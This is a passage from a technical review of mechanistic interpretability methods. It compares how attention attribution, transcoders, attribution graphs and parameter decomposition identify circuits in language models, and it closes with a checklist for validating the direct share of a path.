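HeadVis also revealed a chain of heads that would be hard to find from the text alone. One head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country when one was foreign, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied Zambia features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity.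 When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries they tried, the median was 0.27.

### Replacing attention with features

A more ambitious solution is to break attention into simple parts, as transcoders do for MLPs. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of one query direction and one key direction, but couldn't do so accurately with a reasonable number of active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many other features they added. Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions of attention can't be divided this way, because a head compares queries and keys along many directions at once.

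The research group OpenMOSS has added sparse attention units to attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Users can generate these graphs on Neuronpedia. Each unit is a node in the graph, with a list of the feature pairs that contribute most to where it attends. The units learn their own query and key weights, so a graph could explain their attention well even if the model's original heads compute attention differently.

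In November 2026, nuppal, in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, described an attempt to replace all of GPT-2's attention and MLP layers with transcoders. One kind reconstructs queries and keys, another reconstructs the values that heads copy, and a third replaces the MLPs. The query and key transcoders have separate features, and together they reconstruct the score of each head $h$ as

$$\hat{S}_{h,t,s} = \frac{\hat{q}_{t,h} \cdot \hat{k}_{s,h}}{8},$$

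where $t$ is the query position, $s$ is the key position and 8 is the constant scaling factor. Only about 10 to 20 features are active per token, which leaves between 100 and 400 feature pairs for each head and pair of positions. That is few enough to inspect, but the softmax still makes the tokens compete, and small errors in the scores can shift attention to the wrong token.

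## Whether different methods find the same paths

Two methods can agree about one aspect of a path and disagree about another. In the worked graph with four paths, pruning the feature $m_2$ cut the direct path's net share from 54% to 27%, but both remaining paths kept their signs and their order. So it helps to compare methods separately on a path's sign (whether it raises or lowers the output), the ranking of mediating features, the direct share, and the set of features to keep. Researchers have tested agreement on rankings and sets much more thoroughly than on signs, and have hardly tested it on direct shares.

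### Circuit tracing on a known mechanism

Researchers can test a method on a mechanism already worked out by other means. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of years after it. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on the same model and built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. They selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten highest logits, then varied the starting year and measured which end years each feature directly promoted.

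The most influential features mostly had the expected signs. The strongest feature for the answer "18" lowers the logits of years up to about 12 and raises later ones, which is right for a war that began in 1711. This boundary moves with the starting year in the original neurons but hardly moves in this feature, so the feature would still promote 62 after a starting year of 90. Other features are too narrow, with one contributing only for starting years from 6 to 14 and another only for 11. The transcoder seems to have replaced part of a general comparison with special cases, although Goodfire notes that selecting features over many prompts might have given a cleaner circuit.

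One feature, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promotes years below about 27 and suppresses later ones. The researchers call this seemingly incorrect for the task, but it may not be a mistake. The years from 12 to 26 are valid answers here, and a war that began in 1711 probably ended within a few years. Even a component that works against the right answer can be a real part of the model's computation. For example, Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the logit for the correct answer, "Mary".

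Most comparisons between methods rank components by absolute value, so there is little other evidence on whether methods agree on sign. The common rules agree on the sign of each edge inside an attribution graph because they give it the same weight, but they can disagree outside the graph, as in the earlier normalisation example.

### Do methods rank components alike?

Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK, their method for tracing credit backwards without gradients, against ablation in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each attention head and MLP, they added up how strongly it acted on the scores inside later heads or later MLPs. They then removed its contribution from the input to those later components and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, the Spearman correlation between the two measures was between 0.72 and 0.96. This agreement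 is strong, but the test ranked whole components using averages over 1,000 sentences, which should be easier than ranking single features on one prompt.

Chen and colleagues also checked UNPACK against connections in GPT-2 Small that Wang and colleagues had established by path patching. In one of these, heads that suppress the repeated name affect which tokens the name-copying heads attend to. On 100 prompts, Chen and colleagues started at the receiving heads and ranked the earlier heads by credit. The expected heads appeared in at least 95% of these traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. UNPACK also identified the correct input to the receiving head. The suppressing heads ranked first among the sources of the copying heads' queries but tenth among the sources of their keys.

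The ranking left out heads in the first layer, where UNPACK gives high credit on every prompt, so the test is a better measure of whether UNPACK finds the right heads than of whether it avoids the wrong ones.

Integrated gradients agree less closely with ablation in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026), which studied how a user's suggestion affects a model's reasoning about an ethical dilemma. Im, Oldfield and colleagues trained a small module to edit the residual stream at each token so that the model's predictions matched those it would make with the suggestion added or removed. For each text, they took the five edits with the largest integrated-gradients scores and five random ones, then removed them one at a time. The median Spearman correlation between an edit's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B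 and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters.

Ranking the edits by size alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so the attribution scores added some information, but not much for DeepSeek. Mixing the highest-scoring edits with random ones also makes a high correlation easier to get. Each edit changes the model's whole state at one token, so these figures don't measure how well the two methods would agree about features.

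### The set of edges a method keeps

Researchers have studied the stability of sets mainly in circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs. A typical method scores every edge by its estimated effect on the output, averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured edge effects exactly by intervening on each edge in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With a gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean. The variation in the exact effects can come from the model itself, which may use an edge more on some prompts than on others. The larger variation with the approximation shows that the approximation adds noise of its own.

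They then drew 100 resampled datasets for each task and used each one to search for a circuit. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this score share about 72% of their edges. Newly generated prompts and paraphrases gave higher averages, 0.79 and 0.80.

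Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On the task of predicting a later year in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two versions of the same integrated-gradients method kept 28 and 10 edges. They shared only three, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model's answer on about 20% of prompts, so their performance gives no reason to prefer either. The difference in size exaggerates the disagreement, because the index could have been at most 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one. Méloux and colleagues report similarly low overlaps on the task with Mary and John, but the circuits there failed to match the model on more than two-thirds of prompts, so their disagreement is poor evidence about any real mechanism.

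Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, remove some of the noise by replacing the average-gradient version of integrated gradients with conductance. They prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by how much each one changes the output, while the average-gradient version may not. In the earlier example with $h = x^2$ and $y = h^2$, the output changes by 1 but the average-gradient version gives a score of 2/3, so it would rank that branch below a linear one that changes the output by 0.8.

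In tests on four models and three tasks, conductance gave circuits that were at least as stable under resampling, and often more stable. It did not help with differences in wording. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences, GPT-2 Small's circuits fell into two groups that shared almost no edges, and the groups followed the sentence templates. The overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases may be higher because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide such differences. If a model uses different routes for different templates, a path found with one template is evidence about that template only.

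Some apparent failures also come from how researchers score a circuit. Wu and colleagues divide the change that the circuit produces by the change in the full model, and measure how far the ratio is from 1. If the circuit's change is 0.45 and the full model's is 0.50, the score is 0.1. If they are 0.06 and 0.01, the gap is still 0.05 but the score is 5. Net shares have the same weakness, because they also divide by a total that can be close to zero.

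In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John using a circuit they had specified, so that they could compare methods against a correct answer. The first column of results below gives the chance that a method ranks an edge in this circuit above one outside it. The other columns show how far the behaviour of circuits found in two ordinary models departs from that of the full models on the same task. These scores are averaged over circuit sizes, and 0 is best.

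| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Plain gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than random scores at finding the known circuit, though it was the best method on GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow. It also tests each edge alone, so it can miss what happens when several edges change together. Exact measurements of single edges are therefore not a safe standard for judging sets of edges. The four methods also perform nearly the same on GPT-2 Small but differ widely on the known circuit, so a set of edges that reproduces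 a model's behaviour is weak evidence that the model uses those edges.

Stable sets are possible. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well. In image classification, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits from 40 runs with different random seeds. Those runs all used the same method and image classes, so the result shows that the method is repeatable, but not that a different method would find the same circuit.

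### A graph with 158 parts and a graph with 14

The clearest case of two sets for one prediction comes from a method that splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

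$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^T.$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns. An additional term makes up any difference between their sum and the original weights.

The decomposition is trained so that only a few subcomponents matter on any input. The output also has to stay nearly the same when the unimportant ones are partly or wholly removed, in any combination. Checking every combination is impossible, so an adversarial optimiser searches for the most damaging ones. If the output only had to stay the same with all the unimportant subcomponents switched off, there could be a separate subcomponent for every training text that produced the right output for that text. Together these would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model computes. The finished decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents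 in use, in the attention layers as well as the MLPs.

To separate direct effects from indirect ones, Bushnaq and colleagues weight an edge from subcomponent $c'$ to subcomponent $c$ by

$$a_{c'}\, g_{c'} \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*}.$$

Here $a$ is the dot product of a subcomponent's reading direction with its input, and $g$ is its importance on this prompt, between 0 and 1. The star means that the derivative stops at every subcomponent except the source, so an effect is direct if it passes through no other subcomponent. Attention heads also consist of subcomponents, so information that a head carries from one token to another takes an indirect path here but could form a single direct edge in a transcoder graph.

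Given "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the graph for this prediction in two ways. The first required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial ablation of the omitted subcomponents, and it kept 158 subcomponents. The second only required the prediction to hold when all the omitted subcomponents were ablated together, and it kept 14. The smaller graph fails completely under adversarial ablation.

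In both graphs, the two strongest direct edges to the output come from the same two subcomponents, in the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 (the model's layers are numbered 0 to 3). Removing one of these subcomponents from the original model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.243, removing the other lowers it to 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. In this case, then, both graphs are right about which edges are strongest and what their signs are.

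The graphs differ on how information about "<" reaches "v". In the larger graph, attention in layer 1 carries some of it, and attention in layer 2 partly uses this to locate the opening bracket. In the small graph, the main route goes from "<" to layer 2 without passing through layer 1's attention. Yet removing the relevant attention outputs of layer 1 from the original model cuts the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. When the researchers made the same removal in the larger graph with everything outside it switched off, the probability stayed at about 1, so anyone relying on that test would have wrongly concluded that layer 1 was unnecessary.

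A second example suggests why switching everything off is so lenient. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The two pruned graphs give:

| What happens to the parts outside the graph | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| All switched off | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Removed at random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Removed adversarially | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

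In the first two tests, both graphs give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. Switching off the other parts also removes the paths that favour other words, so six subcomponents that promote "her" are enough. These six don't suppress the competing paths, though, and an adversary can leave those paths on while switching off whatever normally suppresses them. The six closely match the strongest subcomponents on the larger graph's two main paths, so the small graph is a fair list of the most important parts, but it doesn't describe how the model computes its answer.

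Adversarial testing can also be too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an adversary can exploit interference in circuitry that the model isn't using, which would force a graph to keep parts that never matter in practice. They don't settle how much robustness is enough, but suggest testing against the ablations one realistically expects to perform. The true number of parts for ">" could therefore be below 158, but it is unlikely to be near 14.

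### Explaining a graph and explaining a computation

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that even a good attribution graph doesn't explain how a network computes its answer. Their own graphs show how strongly one part influenced another on a given run, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the output from the graph alone. A single edge weight can also be misleading. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change upstream has almost no effect and the edge gets a weight near zero, even though removing the upstream part altogether could redirect the head.

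Users of transcoders can reply that the function connecting the nodes in a local replacement model is known. Each feature adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a threshold. Given the weights per unit of activation, the biases and the thresholds, one can calculate every feature's activation and every logit on the recorded prompt. One can also calculate the effects of changing a feature, provided one includes any features that would switch on as a result. So the complete graph, with this extra information, does describe a computation.

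An unpruned attribution graph is a computation, because it contains enough to calculate the answer. However, it is the computation of the replacement model, with attention patterns frozen and errors added as constants, and researchers still have to show that the original model computes the answer the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues object that transcoders have a different architecture from the model they imitate and may learn a structure the model lacks. VPD works with the model's own weights but leaves complicated interactions between them, which its edges reduce to single numbers. A pruned diagram of a few supernodes isn't even a computation, because it no longer contains enough to calculate the answer.

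### Has anyone compared direct shares?

No published study seems to split the same effect into direct and indirect shares under two attribution rules and compare the results. The closest is an experiment by Arora and colleagues, who scored edges between neurons with integrated gradients and with the total and direct versions of RelP. They compared how well the resulting circuits preserved the model's choice of verb, but not how much of any neuron's effect was direct under each rule.

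Direct shares from different kinds of graph may not measure the same thing. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes graphs of how a reasoning model differs from its base model. Only features of that difference become nodes, and the base model's MLPs are treated as part of the connections between nodes. An edge therefore includes effects that pass through those MLPs, which a standard attribution graph would divide into several steps. Even if all the graphs described the same model, direct shares should be higher in this kind of graph. They should be lower in a VPD graph, where every attention step is a node.

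The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. For a few hundred pairs of features, a researcher could calculate the direct share from the path weights. They could then measure it by setting each source to zero in the local replacement model, once with the mediating features held fixed and once with them free to respond. The two shares can differ only if some feature crosses its threshold, so comparing them would show how often thresholds matter. Repeating the experiment with a second transcoder would probably reveal larger differences, since a new dictionary can remove whole steps from a path.

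### Dead salmon and random networks

Agreement between methods is less reassuring if the methods would also agree about a network that computes nothing useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to emotions. The analysis tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

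The paper collects similar results from interpretability research, including sparse autoencoders that find readable features in transformers with random weights and methods that find circuits in random toy networks. In its own example, a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from the internal states of an untrained language model, which had never learned to use that information.

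The deeper problem is that an explanation may not be identifiable, meaning that an incompatible alternative fits the evidence equally well. In that case, collecting more of the same evidence won't help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. Sometimes the range of permitted explanations is so wide that many fit, and the remedy is to restrict it, for example by requiring simplicity. In other cases the network has several routes that can each produce the output on their own, which calls for more varied interventions.

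A feature's direct share can depend on the choice of transcoder. In the Copenhagen example, it is 20% with one transcoder and 100% with another that is equally accurate. Choosing the simpler transcoder doesn't necessarily give the right share, since it may skip a step that the original model takes. Ablating one route at a time can also miss that route's effect if a parallel route compensates for it.

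The paper argues that even if a trained network implements one particular algorithm, better methods can find it only if the evidence singles it out. This seems right, but non-identifiability is a matter of degree. The evidence may firmly establish that a "Texas" step exists, because replacing the features for that step changed the answer to match, and still leave the direct share undetermined.

Comparison with random networks exposes results that a method would produce for almost any network, but it cannot show which of two explanations is better when both beat the baseline. For an attribution graph, a fully random version of the model would also need its own transcoder. The paper suggests baselines that take less computation, such as randomly rotating the residual stream at one layer or shuffling the inputs, which need at most about one forward pass each. Twenty random versions are enough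 for a basic significance test, because the smallest possible p-value is then $1/21$, or just under 0.05.

### A procedure for checking a path

Suppose a researcher wants to report that 30% of the effect of "Dallas" on the logit for "Austin" is direct. The evidence supports the following checks:

1. Define the share before calculating it. Name the source, the target, the baseline and the convention (net, gross or influence), and say whether attention heads and attention patterns count as mediators.
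2. Calculate the share on the complete graph, before pruning or grouping features, and record how much of the target's input comes from error nodes.
3. Set the source to zero in the local replacement model, with the mediating features first fixed and then free to respond. If the share changes, find out which features crossed their thresholds.
4. Repeat the calculation with another dictionary, preferably a per-layer transcoder if the first was cross-layer, or with neurons.
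5. Repeat it on many prompts and report the spread. Keep different sentence templates apart. For the set of features kept, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.
6. Change the mediating features in the original model and look for effects beyond the first step, where agreement is not almost guaranteed. Let attention patterns respond in at least one version of the test.
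7. Test the pruned graph by removing the features outside it in random and deliberately damaging combinations, as well as all at once.
8. Run the same analysis on prompts without the task, on random features with similar activity, and on about 20 randomised versions of the model's states or inputs.

If the direct path raises the logit for "Austin" in every test but its share of the total effect ranges from 20% to 100%, the researcher should report the sign and the range. An average share would look precise even though the methods give such different results.
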